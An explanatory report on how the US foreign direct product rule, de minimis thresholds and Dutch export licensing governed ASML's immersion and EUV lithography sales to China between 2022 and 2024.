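# How the United States Used the Foreign Direct Product Rule and De Minimis Thresholds to Control ASML's Sales to China

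## How American export law reaches a machine built in the Netherlands

ASML, a Dutch company, builds lithography machines, which use light to print chip circuits onto silicon wafers. It assembles the vast majority of them in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, but the US Commerce Department claims authority over some of its sales to China. In a series of rules that began in October 2022, the department has based this claim on two provisions. The de minimis rule covers a foreign-made product whose American content exceeds a set share of its value. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers a foreign-made product made using American technology, software or tools. Both are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use goods, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

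Customers in China accounted for 36.1% of ASML's net sales in 2024 and 29.1% of its €32.7 billion in 2025, according to the *Strategic report* in its 2025 annual report. The research firm TrendForce put China's share of net system sales, which exclude servicing, at 14% in the second quarter of 2026.

### What ASML sells, and what is American in it

A lithography machine projects light through a patterned plate, the mask, and shrinks the image onto the wafer. The smallest feature it can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

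CD = k₁ × λ / NA

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print has size CD = k₁λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ covers everything else in the process. ASML's immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines use light of 193 nanometres and keep a thin layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to about 1.35. Its EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, with an NA of 0.33 in the standard model. Dividing λ by NA gives about 143 nanometres for immersion DUV and 41 for EUV, so at the same k₁ the EUV machine prints features roughly three and a half times smaller. Chipmakers can close part of that gap by exposing one layer several times through different masks. This is slow and expensive, but it lets a factory without EUV make fairly advanced chips, which is why the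 US government cares about the older machines.

ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines, and Reuters (2026) reported in June that the company says it has never shipped one to China. Most of the dispute therefore concerns two groups of immersion DUV machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and the more capable NXT:2000i and its successors. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) separates the same two groups, because the two older models came under Dutch licensing later than the rest.

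Only some of what goes into an ASML machine is American. The company buys from about 5,100 suppliers, and all the optics come from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT. According to ASML's tax report for 2025, it also has American suppliers and makes certain modules in its own US factories. The clearest example of an American part is the light source of the DUV machines, which comes from Cymer, a San Diego laser maker that ASML bought in 2013. Cymer's DUV business is the only part of the group whose strategic decisions are made outside the Netherlands, according to the tax report, but some of Cymer's manufacturing is done in South Korea. The United States also contributes software and engineering, and 21% of ASML's research and development staff work there.

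None of this shows what percentage of a machine is American. The United States has 19% of ASML's employees and 5% of its patents, but the number of employees does not measure the value of American parts in a machine, and the patent figure is irrelevant because the EAR do not apply to information in a published patent.

The closest thing to an official finding on US content concerns an EUV machine. In January 2020, Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* described an American campaign to stop ASML delivering the machine to a Chinese customer. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government, and White House officials showed the Dutch prime minister a classified intelligence report. *US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China* (2020), a summary on the trade site optics.org, cites Reuters as reporting that a Commerce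 Department audit had found that US-made components made up less than 25% of the machine's value, so American officials could not block the sale themselves. The Dutch government did not renew ASML's export licence, and ASML did not deliver the machine.

That account relies on unnamed sources, includes no exact figure and does not cover DUV machines. It is still believable, because officials with a legal veto would have had little need to lobby a prime minister.

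### De minimis: counting what is inside

The 25% de minimis threshold comes from Part 734 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which defines the regulations' scope. BIS leaves the calculation to the exporter.

1. **Which American items are in the product.** An item counts if the machine needs it to function, if the maker customarily includes it in the sale, and if it leaves the country with the machine. Each one has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code under which the US control list describes it.
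2. **Which of those items are "controlled".** An American part counts only if it would need a US licence to travel to the same destination on its own. A screw or a standard power supply that could go to China freely drops out of the sum. The total can therefore differ by destination for one and the same machine, and it can change when BIS rewrites its control list.
3. **What they are worth.** The exporter uses the fair market price in the country of manufacture, usually what the manufacturer paid. Where buyer and seller belong to the same group and the price between them is below market, the exporter must use the market price. ASML could not shrink the American share by having Cymer sell it cheap lasers.
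4. **What the whole product is worth.** This is the fair market price of the finished machine where the customer buys it.

To apply the de minimis test, the exporter divides the value of the controlled US-origin content by the value of the foreign-made product and multiplies by 100. For most destinations, including China, a product at 25% or less falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under this test. The threshold is 10% for a few countries under the heaviest US sanctions, such as Iran.

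In an example with invented figures, a scanner sells for $50 million and contains $9 million of American parts, of which $5 million could go to China without a licence. The other $4 million is controlled content, which is 8% of the price. At a threshold of 25%, the scanner is outside the EAR and would stay outside until its controlled content passed $12.5 million. If BIS also controlled the other $5 million of parts for China, the share would rise to 18%, still below the threshold.

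At a threshold of 0%, the same scanner is subject to American export law, and it would be even if its only controlled American part were worth $500. A machine with no controlled American content is not covered by the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a short list of products with no de minimis level, meaning a 0% threshold, and its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added certain lithography machines to that list.

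The de minimis rule can exempt American parts only while they are inside a foreign product. A US-origin spare part on a shelf in Veldhoven is subject to the EAR whatever its value, as US-origin goods are anywhere in the world, so the 25% threshold is of little help to a company that wants to repair a machine already in China. The calculation also leaves out technology and source code that engineers used only to design or build the product, so years of American research could contribute to a Dutch machine without raising its percentage of US content.

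### The foreign direct product rule: how the machine came to be

The FDPR covers foreign-made items that the de minimis rule leaves out. It is a group of rules, which the version of Part 734 in force in August 2026 lists under eleven headings, on subjects as varied as satellites, Russia and the weights of AI models. Each rule has a product scope, which describes the item and its link to American technology, and nearly all apply only to certain destinations or recipients.

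A product can have the American link in either of two basic ways. It may be the direct product of US technology or software, meaning that its makers used that technology or software to produce it. Or it may come out of a plant that is itself such a direct product, or out of a plant with a "major component" that is. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, and expressly includes testing equipment. Under the second route, one essential instrument on a foreign factory floor can be enough, if its own makers relied on the right American technology. The rules specify that technology by ECCN, so not every piece of American know-how will do. (In December 2024 BIS wrote a version for chipmaking equipment that also looks at the chips inside a machine.)

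According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the foreign direct product rules (FDPRs) target specific combinations of items, destinations, end users or end uses. Without these limits, they would cover a great deal of the world's electronics. Some apply to particular countries, often those in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Others apply only when a particular company takes part in the deal as buyer, intermediary or final user. Those companies appear on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain goods, with a footnote showing which FDPR applies to them.

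Many of the rules also apply only if the seller knows that the item is going to the country or company in question. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the rules by choosing not to investigate. BIS can also remove any doubt by telling a company that a specific foreign-made item is subject to the EAR.

If a Dutch manufacturer replaced every American part in a machine, the de minimis rule would not cover the machine even at a 0% threshold, because its share of American content would be zero. The FDPR could still cover it if the factory tested each machine on an instrument derived from the specified American technology and the machine was bound for a covered destination.

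Companies that commented on the October 2022 rules warned BIS that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American products to escape the controls, hurting US suppliers. BIS replied that it had refined its licensing policy to reduce that incentive. A manufacturer close to the 25% de minimis threshold can get under it by swapping a few components, but to escape the FDPR it would also have to replace its tools and inherited technology.

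The FDPR and the de minimis rule are separate tests, and a machine that falls outside one can still be subject to the EAR under the other. Press accounts sometimes confuse them. Bits&Chips (2023), a Dutch trade publication, wrote that the FDPR had not affected ASML until then because items with less than 25% US content were exempt, but that threshold is part of the de minimis rule.

### Being subject to the EAR and needing a licence

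Either route establishes only that an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that the United States claims the right to regulate it. This does not by itself mean that anyone needs permission to ship the item, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warns readers twice in the same text against confusing the two.

Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on its ECCN, destination, recipient and use. A Cymer laser of US origin is subject to the EAR in Veldhoven, Dresden and Shanghai, but it may need a licence for Shanghai and not for Dresden. An exception may remove the licence requirement. If none applies, BIS decides the application. After delivery, a change of end user within China counts as a transfer under the EAR and may need its own licence.

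Much of the later diplomacy depends on the distinction between American jurisdiction over an item and the requirement for a licence to export it. A government that wants its companies free of American licensing can ask Washington either to give up jurisdiction over the item or to keep it and waive the licence. The exception to the 0% rule for lithography machines takes the first approach, since the zero threshold does not apply when the exporting country has its own export controls on the equipment. The December 2024 rules used the second, with a list of countries whose exporters are largely exempt from the licence requirement. A waiver is the weaker protection because the item remains under American jurisdiction and BIS can restore the licence requirement by taking a country off the list.

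### The Dutch licence

The Netherlands can regulate ASML's exports regardless of where the components come from, because ASML is a Dutch exporter shipping from Dutch soil. The legal basis is Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the European Union's regulation on dual-use goods. Its Annex I lists items that need a licence to leave the EU, following agreements in international bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states, not including China, that coordinate their export controls. EUV machines are on the Wassenaar list, which is why the sale that Pompeo lobbied against was held up over a Dutch licence.

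The disputed immersion DUV machines needed a different legal basis. Article 9 of the regulation allows a member state to require a licence for items outside Annex I on grounds of public security or human rights. The Dutch government used this power in 2023 to put the more advanced immersion machines on a national list, and it later added the 1970i and 1980i. Such a measure requires neither a unanimous vote in Wassenaar nor the agreement of other EU members. It is legally Dutch policy, whatever part American pressure played in its timing.

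ASML applies for export licences to the Centrale Dienst voor In- en Uitvoer (CDIU), an office of Dutch customs, giving details of the goods, the buyer and the intended use. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs makes the policy decision, and the CDIU issues the licence if the application is approved. Under the EU regulation, the ministry must weigh the country's international commitments, its foreign and security policy, and the risk that the buyer will divert the goods to another use. The EU has no vote on individual applications. In June 2026 the ministry told Reuters that all equipment, components and technology explicitly covered by the rules require a licence, and that it enforces this very strictly.

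When the Dutch and American governments both require a licence for the same machine, ASML needs both licences, and either government can block the sale by refusing. Under Part 734 of the EAR, complying with either the EAR or foreign law does not excuse anyone from complying with the other.

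## October 2022 to June 2024: the first US rules and the zero threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on China's chip industry on 7 October 2022, but none of the foreign direct product rules (FDPRs) in them covered chipmaking tools. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022) created two new FDPRs, one for advanced computing chips and one for goods destined for supercomputers in China. It also widened the Entity List FDPR to require licences for more foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organisations, including several national supercomputer centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. BIS justified the wider rule by noting that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States, where conventional controls have little effect. Much the same is true of Dutch lithography machines, but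 BIS wrote no FDPR for chipmaking equipment until December 2024.

### How the October 2022 rule affected ASML

BIS created a new ECCN, 3B090, for chipmaking equipment that needs a licence for China, but this did not directly affect ASML's machines. The 3B090 entries that BIS kept when it reorganised its list a year later all describe deposition tools, which lay thin films on a wafer.

A new end-use control mattered more. It required a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary one, if the exporter knew it was going to a factory in China that made advanced chips. BIS would normally refuse the licence, but it promised case-by-case review for factories with owners from the US or allied countries. For ASML, the control covered American-made spare parts, including those from Cymer. It did not cover a finished machine from Veldhoven with 25% or less controlled American content, because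 such a machine was not subject to the EAR.

BIS also restricted what "US persons" may do. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and American companies. From 12 October 2022 they needed a licence to ship equipment to China that would help produce advanced chips, to help ship it, or to service it there, even if the equipment was not subject to the EAR. An American engineer repairing an entirely Dutch machine in Shanghai could therefore break American law. BIS based this rule on its existing power to control American support for weapons of mass destruction. It argued that China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry, so an American supplier often cannot tell what the chips are for. BIS expected the main part of the requirement to produce about five licence applications a year.

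ASML's reaction was much broader than that estimate suggests. On the day the restriction took effect, an internal email from its American management was circulating on social media. According to EMSNow's *ASML Tells Employees to Stop Servicing Chinese Customers; TSMC Gets One-Year Waiver*, the email told US employees to stop servicing, shipping to or supporting any customer in China "until further notice". It applied to American citizens, green card holders and foreign nationals living in the United States. ASML confirmed to Koc (2022), a Bloomberg reporter, that the email was genuine and called the instruction a precaution. The BIS restriction concerned advanced chips, but ASML had not yet worked out which Chinese factories made them, so it withdrew its US staff from all Chinese factories.

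ASML's sales were less affected, and its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said a week later that the company could keep shipping its less advanced machines to China from Europe, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). ASML put the total indirect effect of the American measures at about 5% of its order backlog. The effect was presumably indirect because a Chinese factory that cannot buy American deposition and etching tools has less use for a new lithography machine.

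### The Dutch regulation of 2023

The October 2022 rule gave the United States little direct control over complete immersion machines, and American officials had been asking the Dutch government for help since before the rule was published. Members of the Dutch parliament had already asked about a Bloomberg report that on 1 June 2022 Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, requested a ban on exports of older DUV machines. The Dutch government acknowledged in written answers that it held regular talks with the United States, at political and official level, about exports of chip technology. In December the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported an agreement to limit such exports to China. Answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, referred members who asked about the report to a letter of 1 December and a confidential briefing.

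Observers had long expected the Netherlands and Japan to introduce controls that mirrored the American ones, according to WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023). Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch minister for foreign trade, announced the Dutch measures on 8 March 2023 in a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). She wrote that technological developments and the geopolitical situation had led the government to conclude that controls were needed, and that talks with "international partners" also showed this need. The letter does not name the United States or China. Its stated aims are to prevent unwanted uses of Dutch goods, such as in weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

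Schreinemacher would have preferred a joint decision in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which would have put the machines on the common EU list. But Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so she considered agreement unlikely and chose a national list.

The result was the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), which was published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. It requires a licence to export certain lithography, deposition and other equipment, and specially designed parts, software and technology, from the Netherlands to anywhere outside the EU. An immersion DUV machine needs a licence if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less and has an overlay error of at most 1.50 nanometres. Overlay error is how far a new pattern is out of line with one already printed on the wafer. According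 to Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures*, ASML understood these limits to cover only the NXT:2000i and its successors among its immersion machines. ASML expected no material effect on its finances.

The government estimated that companies would file 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that. Members of parliament asked why the March letter had not mentioned China. In an answer published in April, Schreinemacher said that Dutch export policy is country-neutral and that officials judge each application by the product, its possible uses, the end user and the destination (Tweede Kamer, 2023). The regulation is neutral in form, but Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* called it no secret that the industry expected refusals for Chinese customers. The article also cited a Reuters report that Washington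 was still not satisfied.

### October 2023: a threshold of zero for two older machines

The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i still did not need Dutch export licences, and BIS targeted them next. It published its revised rule on chipmaking equipment on 25 October 2023, about a week after releasing the text, and most of the rule took effect on 17 November. BIS abolished 3B090, moved its contents into the older code 3B001, and added immersion lithography there as 3B001.f.1.b. That code covers a machine if it uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more and meets limits on resolution and overlay.

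The Bureau of Industry and Security calculates resolution with the Rayleigh formula, fixing k₁ at 0.25, and the code covers machines with a result of 45 nanometres or less. A machine using 193-nanometre light meets that limit only if its numerical aperture (NA) is at least 1.07. NA cannot exceed 1 in air, so the code excludes 193-nanometre machines without water between lens and wafer. An immersion machine with an NA of 1.35 has a resolution of about 36 nanometres, so the code covers it. Older and newer immersion models both meet the limit, so resolution does not distinguish between them.

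BIS divided the machines into two bands by overlay, the error in aligning one pattern with the last. When a factory builds up one layer through several exposures, an error of a nanometre or two can spoil the chip. Code 3B001.f.1.b.2.a covers machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, the same limit as in the Dutch regulation. Code 3B001.f.1.b.2.b covers those above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres.

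BIS added a new paragraph to the EAR, §734.4(a)(3), which applied a 0% de minimis threshold only to the band from 1.50 to 2.4 nanometres, subject to two limits.

The first is that the zero threshold applies only when the machine is destined for developing or producing advanced-node chips. BIS defined these as logic chips with a non-planar transistor design or a production node of 16/14 nanometres or less, NAND memory with at least 128 layers, and DRAM memory with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Section C.5 of BIS's explanation of the rule refers to advanced-node chips in general, but the legal text applies the zero threshold only to the logic chips. A 1980i for a Chinese memory factory therefore stayed under the ordinary 25% threshold, as did one for a factory making 28-nanometre logic chips with planar (flat) transistors.

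The other limit is an exception for countries with their own controls. The zero threshold does not apply if the country from which the machine was first exported "has a commodity specified on an export control list". That wording is vague, since almost every industrial country lists some commodity. Section C.5 makes clear that the country must maintain an equivalent control on equipment with the same parameters, in which case BIS sees no need to add its own. A footnote to the paragraph mentions only Japan, which had put immersion lithography equipment on its control list in July 2023. The Dutch list stopped at 1.50 nanometres, so the exception did not cover the 1970i and 1980i. BIS also still claimed jurisdiction over machines shipped from a country without an equivalent control, which prevents a manufacturer from gaining the exemption in one country and shipping from another.

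The position of ASML's immersion machines in late November 2023 was as follows.

| | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | NXT:2000i and later |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay | Above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nm | 1.50 nm or less |
| US code | 3B001.f.1.b.2.b | 3B001.f.1.b.2.a |
| De minimis threshold for an advanced logic factory in China | 0% | 25% |
| Dutch export licence | Not required | Required |

ASML (2024) confirmed this division the following September, when it linked §734.4(a)(3) to the 1970i and 1980i and noted that the 2000i and later machines already needed Dutch licences.

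A 1980i scanner with 8% controlled American content, for example, became subject to the EAR on 17 November 2023 if it was going to an advanced logic factory in China. It then needed an American licence, which BIS would normally refuse unless the factory's owner was from the United States or an allied country. A 2000i with the same American content remained outside the EAR, and the Dutch government decided whether it could be exported.

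The United States claimed more authority over the older machines than over the newer ones, probably because the Netherlands already controlled the 2000i. The exception would therefore have cancelled a zero threshold for that machine. BIS aimed the provision at the older machines, which the Dutch regulation did not cover.

The rule affected few customers. According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), discussions with the US government had clarified that the rule covered certain mid-range immersion machines, and only at a limited number of advanced factories.

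Under the same rule, individual US persons working for companies headquartered in the United States or closely allied countries no longer needed a BIS licence for the activities restricted in 2022. This restriction therefore no longer stopped ASML's American engineers from supporting Chinese customers. The exemption did not cover American companies, so Cymer itself remained bound by the restriction.

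### Acting alone, and designing out American parts

Many of the companies that commented on the October 2022 rule objected that the United States had acted without its allies (Topic 2 in BIS's printed replies). They noted that Congress had stated a preference for multilateral controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and argued that foreign products outside American control could make unilateral measures useless. BIS answered that the same law permits action before a formal agreement when national security requires it, and that it was imposing the controls because it expected the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt them.

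That is a weak answer. Schreinemacher had told the Dutch parliament seven months earlier that Wassenaar was unlikely to agree because Russia could block any proposal. The allied controls that existed by October 2023 were national measures, and the Netherlands had deliberately made its own narrower than BIS wanted.

Under Topic 3, many commenters shared the aims of the controls but argued that they would lose their effect as customers designed out American items and used substitutes. In reply, BIS offered a licensing policy that considers how easily a buyer could replace an American item. If a foreign-made product outside the EAR performs the same function, BIS presumes that it will approve the licence, because a refusal would only give the sale to a competitor. The agency also gave American and allied toolmakers until the end of 2025 to find alternatives to certain suppliers in China.

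These replies concern the 2022 rule. The commenters could not have addressed the zero threshold, because it first appeared in the document containing the replies. It changes the incentive they described, since a manufacturer would now have to replace every controlled American part, rather than just a few, to free a machine from it. That redesign would hardly have been worth the cost for two ageing models with a light source from an American company. The warning has more force for future products, where a European or Asian supplier that can promise no controlled American content has an advantage over a supplier in San Diego.

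### Objections in the Dutch parliament

Dutch politicians objected to the zero threshold before it took effect. On 24 October 2023, members of the Christian Democratic CDA, the liberal D66 and the pro-European Volt questioned Schreinemacher about it. They wanted the government to defend ASML more strongly in Washington, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China*. The article cited a Het Financieele Dagblad report that the new rule had taken control over ASML's exports to China away from the Netherlands. Mustafa Amhaouch of the CDA complained that "unilaterally the rules have been changed" (The Next Web, 2023).

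The newspaper's claim was too broad, because the Dutch government still decided whether the 2000i and all newer machines could be exported. But the complaint was fair for the 1970i and 1980i. The Netherlands had chosen to leave these two machines out of its controls, and the United States now required a licence for them because they contained a few American parts. The exception would let the Dutch government decide on these exports again, but only if it adopted the control it had declined to impose in June.

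### A withdrawn licence and the question of repairs

Dutch licensing could also be strict. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly withdrawn a licence for 2023 shipments of NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines, affecting a small number of customers in China. Both models belong to the newer group, so the zero threshold did not apply to them. Under the 2023 regulation, the minister may withdraw a licence if the applicant supplied false information or broke the licence's conditions, or for reasons of foreign and security policy.

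When the broadcaster KRDO reported the withdrawal, the United States had been pressing the Dutch government for several years to limit chip-related exports. That pressure makes American influence plausible, but it is not evidence that the United States made a request about these particular shipments.

Members of parliament asked the minister whether the withdrawal served any purpose (Tweede Kamer, 2024). They asked whether China might be using machines of this type to make military equipment, whether stopping the last few deliveries would hinder its defence industry, and what the Netherlands and Europe would gain by keeping China from making advanced chips that were widely available on the world market. The minister answered in writing that Dutch military intelligence had found that China seeks foreign expertise, including Dutch knowledge of lithography, for its own military technology (Tweede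 Kamer, 2024). The minister added that officials weigh the risk of unwanted end use in each case.

Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) cited reports that by April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to order companies to stop servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese factories had bought before the Dutch controls applied. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, was due to visit the following week.

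Servicing was a weak point in the American rules. BIS could require a licence for an American spare part going to an advanced factory, but it had just exempted ASML's American engineers, and it had no comparable control over a Dutch engineer using a part made in Europe. The Dutch government had more power over servicing because its regulation already required licences for specially designed parts and software for the 2000i and later machines. It could make repairs to those machines difficult by refusing the licences. It had no equivalent power over the 1970i and 1980i, which were still not on its list in June 2024.

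## July to December 2024: the Dutch take back licensing and Washington writes a wider rule

In mid-July 2024 the Biden administration was telling officials in Tokyo and The Hague that it might apply the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to their countries' chip-equipment makers, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Quartz. This threat was broader than the American push in the spring, which had focused on the servicing of machines already in Chinese factories. Silicon UK's *US Considers Further Chip Restrictions For China* described the threat as a response to ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron continuing to give China access to advanced chip technology. Alan Estevez of the Commerce Department had already visited both countries to seek a wider version of a 2023 agreement.

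The allies saw the FDPR as "draconian", according to Semafor's *US weighs stricter controls on Chinese semiconductors* (2024). Fortune's *US preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (2024) reported that American toolmakers such as KLA had argued for months that unilateral US restrictions on important Chinese companies put them at a disadvantage, because ASML and Tokyo Electron did not face equally strict rules at home. ASML had a lot to lose, since China accounted for nearly half of its revenue in the second quarter of 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *ASML’s China Sales Surge Highlights Risk of Tighter US Curbs* (2024).

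Two weeks later, on 31 July, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Tokyo Electron Dodge New US Chip Export Rules, For Now* (2024) reported that the administration was planning to exempt both companies, though its sources warned that the plans could still change. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ similarly reported that a new FDPR would stop many countries from supplying about half a dozen of China's most advanced chip factories but would exclude shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Shares in ASML and Tokyo Electron rose sharply.

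Fortune later called the threat a "hardball negotiation tactic", meant to make the allies adopt their own controls. The Dutch government adopted one in September, and the final American rule in December exempted the Netherlands. None of these reports describes a bargain, though the sequence would fit one. The Dutch government also had its own reason to act, because it could take back decisions about two ASML machines from Washington.

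### The Dutch licence for the 1970i and 1980i

The Dutch government published its measure on 6 September 2024, and it took effect the next day. It extended the Dutch licence requirement to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, the two immersion machines that the 2023 regulation had left out. Reinette Klever, who had become minister for foreign trade in July, said the measure was needed for security because technological advances had increased the risks of exporting this equipment, especially in the current geopolitical situation.

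The measure triggered the exception in §734.4(a)(3) of the EAR. Because the Netherlands now controlled exports of the two machines itself, the de minimis threshold for them rose from 0% to the ordinary 25%. ASML cited the US provision in its announcement and said it would now apply to the Dutch government for licences, rather than to the US government. Its applications would go to the customs office CDIU instead of BIS. ASML called this a "technical change" and expected no effect on its financial outlook.

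In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) clarified the exception for countries with "a" commodity on their control lists by changing "a" to "this". The footnote in the later BIS text now names the Netherlands alongside Japan, although it dates the Dutch listing to 9 September, two days after the date ASML gave.

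ASML still needed a licence to sell to an advanced logic factory, but the Dutch government now decided instead of BIS. BIS would normally have refused, while the Dutch government reviews applications case by case and might approve the sale.

For other Chinese customers, the change created a new licence requirement. The 0% threshold had never covered a 1980i sold to a factory making 28-nanometre chips with flat transistors. From 7 September that sale needed a Dutch licence, because the Dutch requirement does not depend on what the buyer makes.

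On 8 September, China's commerce ministry said it was dissatisfied with the Dutch decision and accused the United States of coercing other countries into tighter controls to preserve its hegemony. The complaint was weak for advanced logic factories, since the Dutch measure only replaced an American requirement that was at least as strict. It was stronger for ordinary factories, which had faced no such requirement before.

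On the day of the Dutch announcement, BIS published a rule on technologies that partner countries had begun to control, including quantum computers and some chipmaking tools. It added licence requirements, with an exception for countries that had equivalent controls. The rule did not concern the 1970i and 1980i, but like §734.4(a)(3), it eased American licensing for allies that adopted the controls themselves.

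### The December 2024 rule looks inside the machine

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its wider rule on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until the end of the month to comply with the main parts. BIS had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign tools that were made with American technology or could not work without components made with it. It responded with two new foreign direct product rules, one for the most advanced equipment going anywhere in China and another for a broader range of equipment going to particular companies.

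ASML's EUV machines and the NXT:2000i and its successors stayed under code 3B001.f.1, which the countrywide rule covers. BIS moved the 1970i and 1980i to a new code, 3B993.f.1, for equipment that can help make advanced chips but also has legitimate uses in making older types of chips. The agency concluded that such equipment did not warrant a countrywide licence requirement or a presumption of denial.

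The countrywide rule, in §734.9(k), is the equipment FDPR. It covers a foreign-made tool on the list if the seller knows that it is going to Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China, and if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The tool is the direct product of controlled American software or technology for developing or producing such equipment.
2. The tool comes from a plant outside the United States that is itself a direct product of specified American technology or software, or that has a major component that is.
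3. The tool contains something that came from such a plant.

The condition about contents is the hardest for ASML to avoid, because a lithography machine contains many chips. BIS explains that one chip is enough to meet it if the chip's factory used a single qualifying American-derived tool, and it counts assembly, testing and packaging as part of chip production. A chip could therefore bring a machine under the rule because of the instrument that tested it, even if no American company designed, made or sold the chip.

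BIS also added a presumption that any listed tool containing at least one integrated circuit meets the product test of the FDPR. The presumption appears in Red Flag 26, a warning sign in BIS's guidance to exporters. BIS based it on supply-chain data showing that American tools, and foreign tools derived from American technology, are widespread in chip factories. An exporter can rebut the presumption, but only before shipping. For a scanner, that would mean tracing every chip to its factory and establishing what equipment the factory used.

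These conditions cover plants outside the United States, so a chip made in Arizona would not meet the third one. BIS closed that gap with two more 0% de minimis provisions. Under §734.4(a)(8), equipment on the countrywide list that is going to China has no de minimis allowance if it contains an American-origin chip listed in Category 3, 4 or 5 of the US control list, whatever the chip's value. Section 734.4(a)(9) does the same for equipment covered by the company-based rule.

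Removing the American parts from an NXT:2000i would not necessarily free it from American jurisdiction. If ASML left one listed American chip in the machine, the 0% provision would apply. Replacing that chip with one from Taiwan would leave no American parts, but the machine would still fall under the FDPR if the Taiwanese factory had used a qualifying tool. To avoid both rules, ASML would have to find chips from factories without such tools and make sure that neither its own designs nor its own plant met the first two conditions.

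Companies had warned that foreign manufacturers would design American components out of their products. The December rule makes doing so nearly useless for this equipment. It still leaves an incentive to build chip factories that contain no American-derived tools, which is a much larger undertaking than replacing parts and close to what China's government is already trying to do.

### Who is exempt

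This broad jurisdiction led to few new licence requirements for ASML. The exempted-country list, Supplement No. 4 to Part 742, has 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. A company located in one of them needs no US licence to ship a tool that is subject to the EAR only because of the equipment FDPR or the corresponding 0% de minimis rule. The exemption does not apply if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. South Korea is not on the list, although according to the July reports BIS was expected to exempt it too.

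A country outside the list can get the same relief by adopting equivalent controls. BIS requires it to put the item on its control list and apply "the same license review policy", so a government that lists the right machines but approves more sales than BIS does would not qualify. The Netherlands does not have to meet this test because it is on the list by name. BIS said it chose the listed countries because their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the legal power to control the equipment.

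The exemption depends on where the exporter is, so it covers a shipment from Veldhoven but not one from a warehouse in Taiwan. It applies to exports and re-exports, but not to transfers within China. A machine with more than 25% controlled American content is still subject to the EAR under the ordinary de minimis rule. BIS can change the list of exempt countries by regulation, and a bill introduced later, the MATCH Act, would narrow the exemption by statute.

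### Tracing a 1980i to a Footnote 5 company

The company-based rule is the Footnote 5 FDPR, in §734.9(e)(3). BIS initially gave 16 organisations on the Entity List a "Footnote 5" designation because they supported, or could support, China's production of advanced chips. The rule applies when the seller knows that a designated organisation is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into something such an organisation makes, buys or orders. The tool must meet conditions similar to those in the equipment FDPR, including the condition about chips, but the Footnote 5 rule's list also includes 3B993, which covers the 1970i and 1980i.

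Section 744.11(a)(2)(v) determines whether such a machine needs a US licence, and it works differently from the countrywide exemption. The table covers a new 1980i with less than 25% controlled American content. The recipient in every case is a Footnote 5 company in China, and ASML is the exporter in the first three.

| Route | US licence under §744.11(a)(2)(v)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped from the Netherlands | No | The Netherlands is on the exempted-country list |
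| Shipped from South Korea | Yes, unless South Korea has an equivalent control | South Korea is in Country Group A:5, a US list of close partners, but not on the exempted-country list |
| Shipped from Taiwan | Yes | Taiwan is outside Country Group A:5 |
| Transferred from another user in China | Yes | The requirement covers 3B993 equipment whatever the nationality of the seller's parent |

The machine ASML ships from Veldhoven to the Footnote 5 company is presumably subject to the EAR, because it contains chips. But no part of the licence requirement applies to a Dutch company shipping it from the Netherlands, and §734.4(a)(3) no longer applies either, because the Dutch list now includes the machine. ASML needs only the Dutch licence. A Chinese-owned dealer in the Netherlands, however, would need an American licence to sell the same machine to the same customer.

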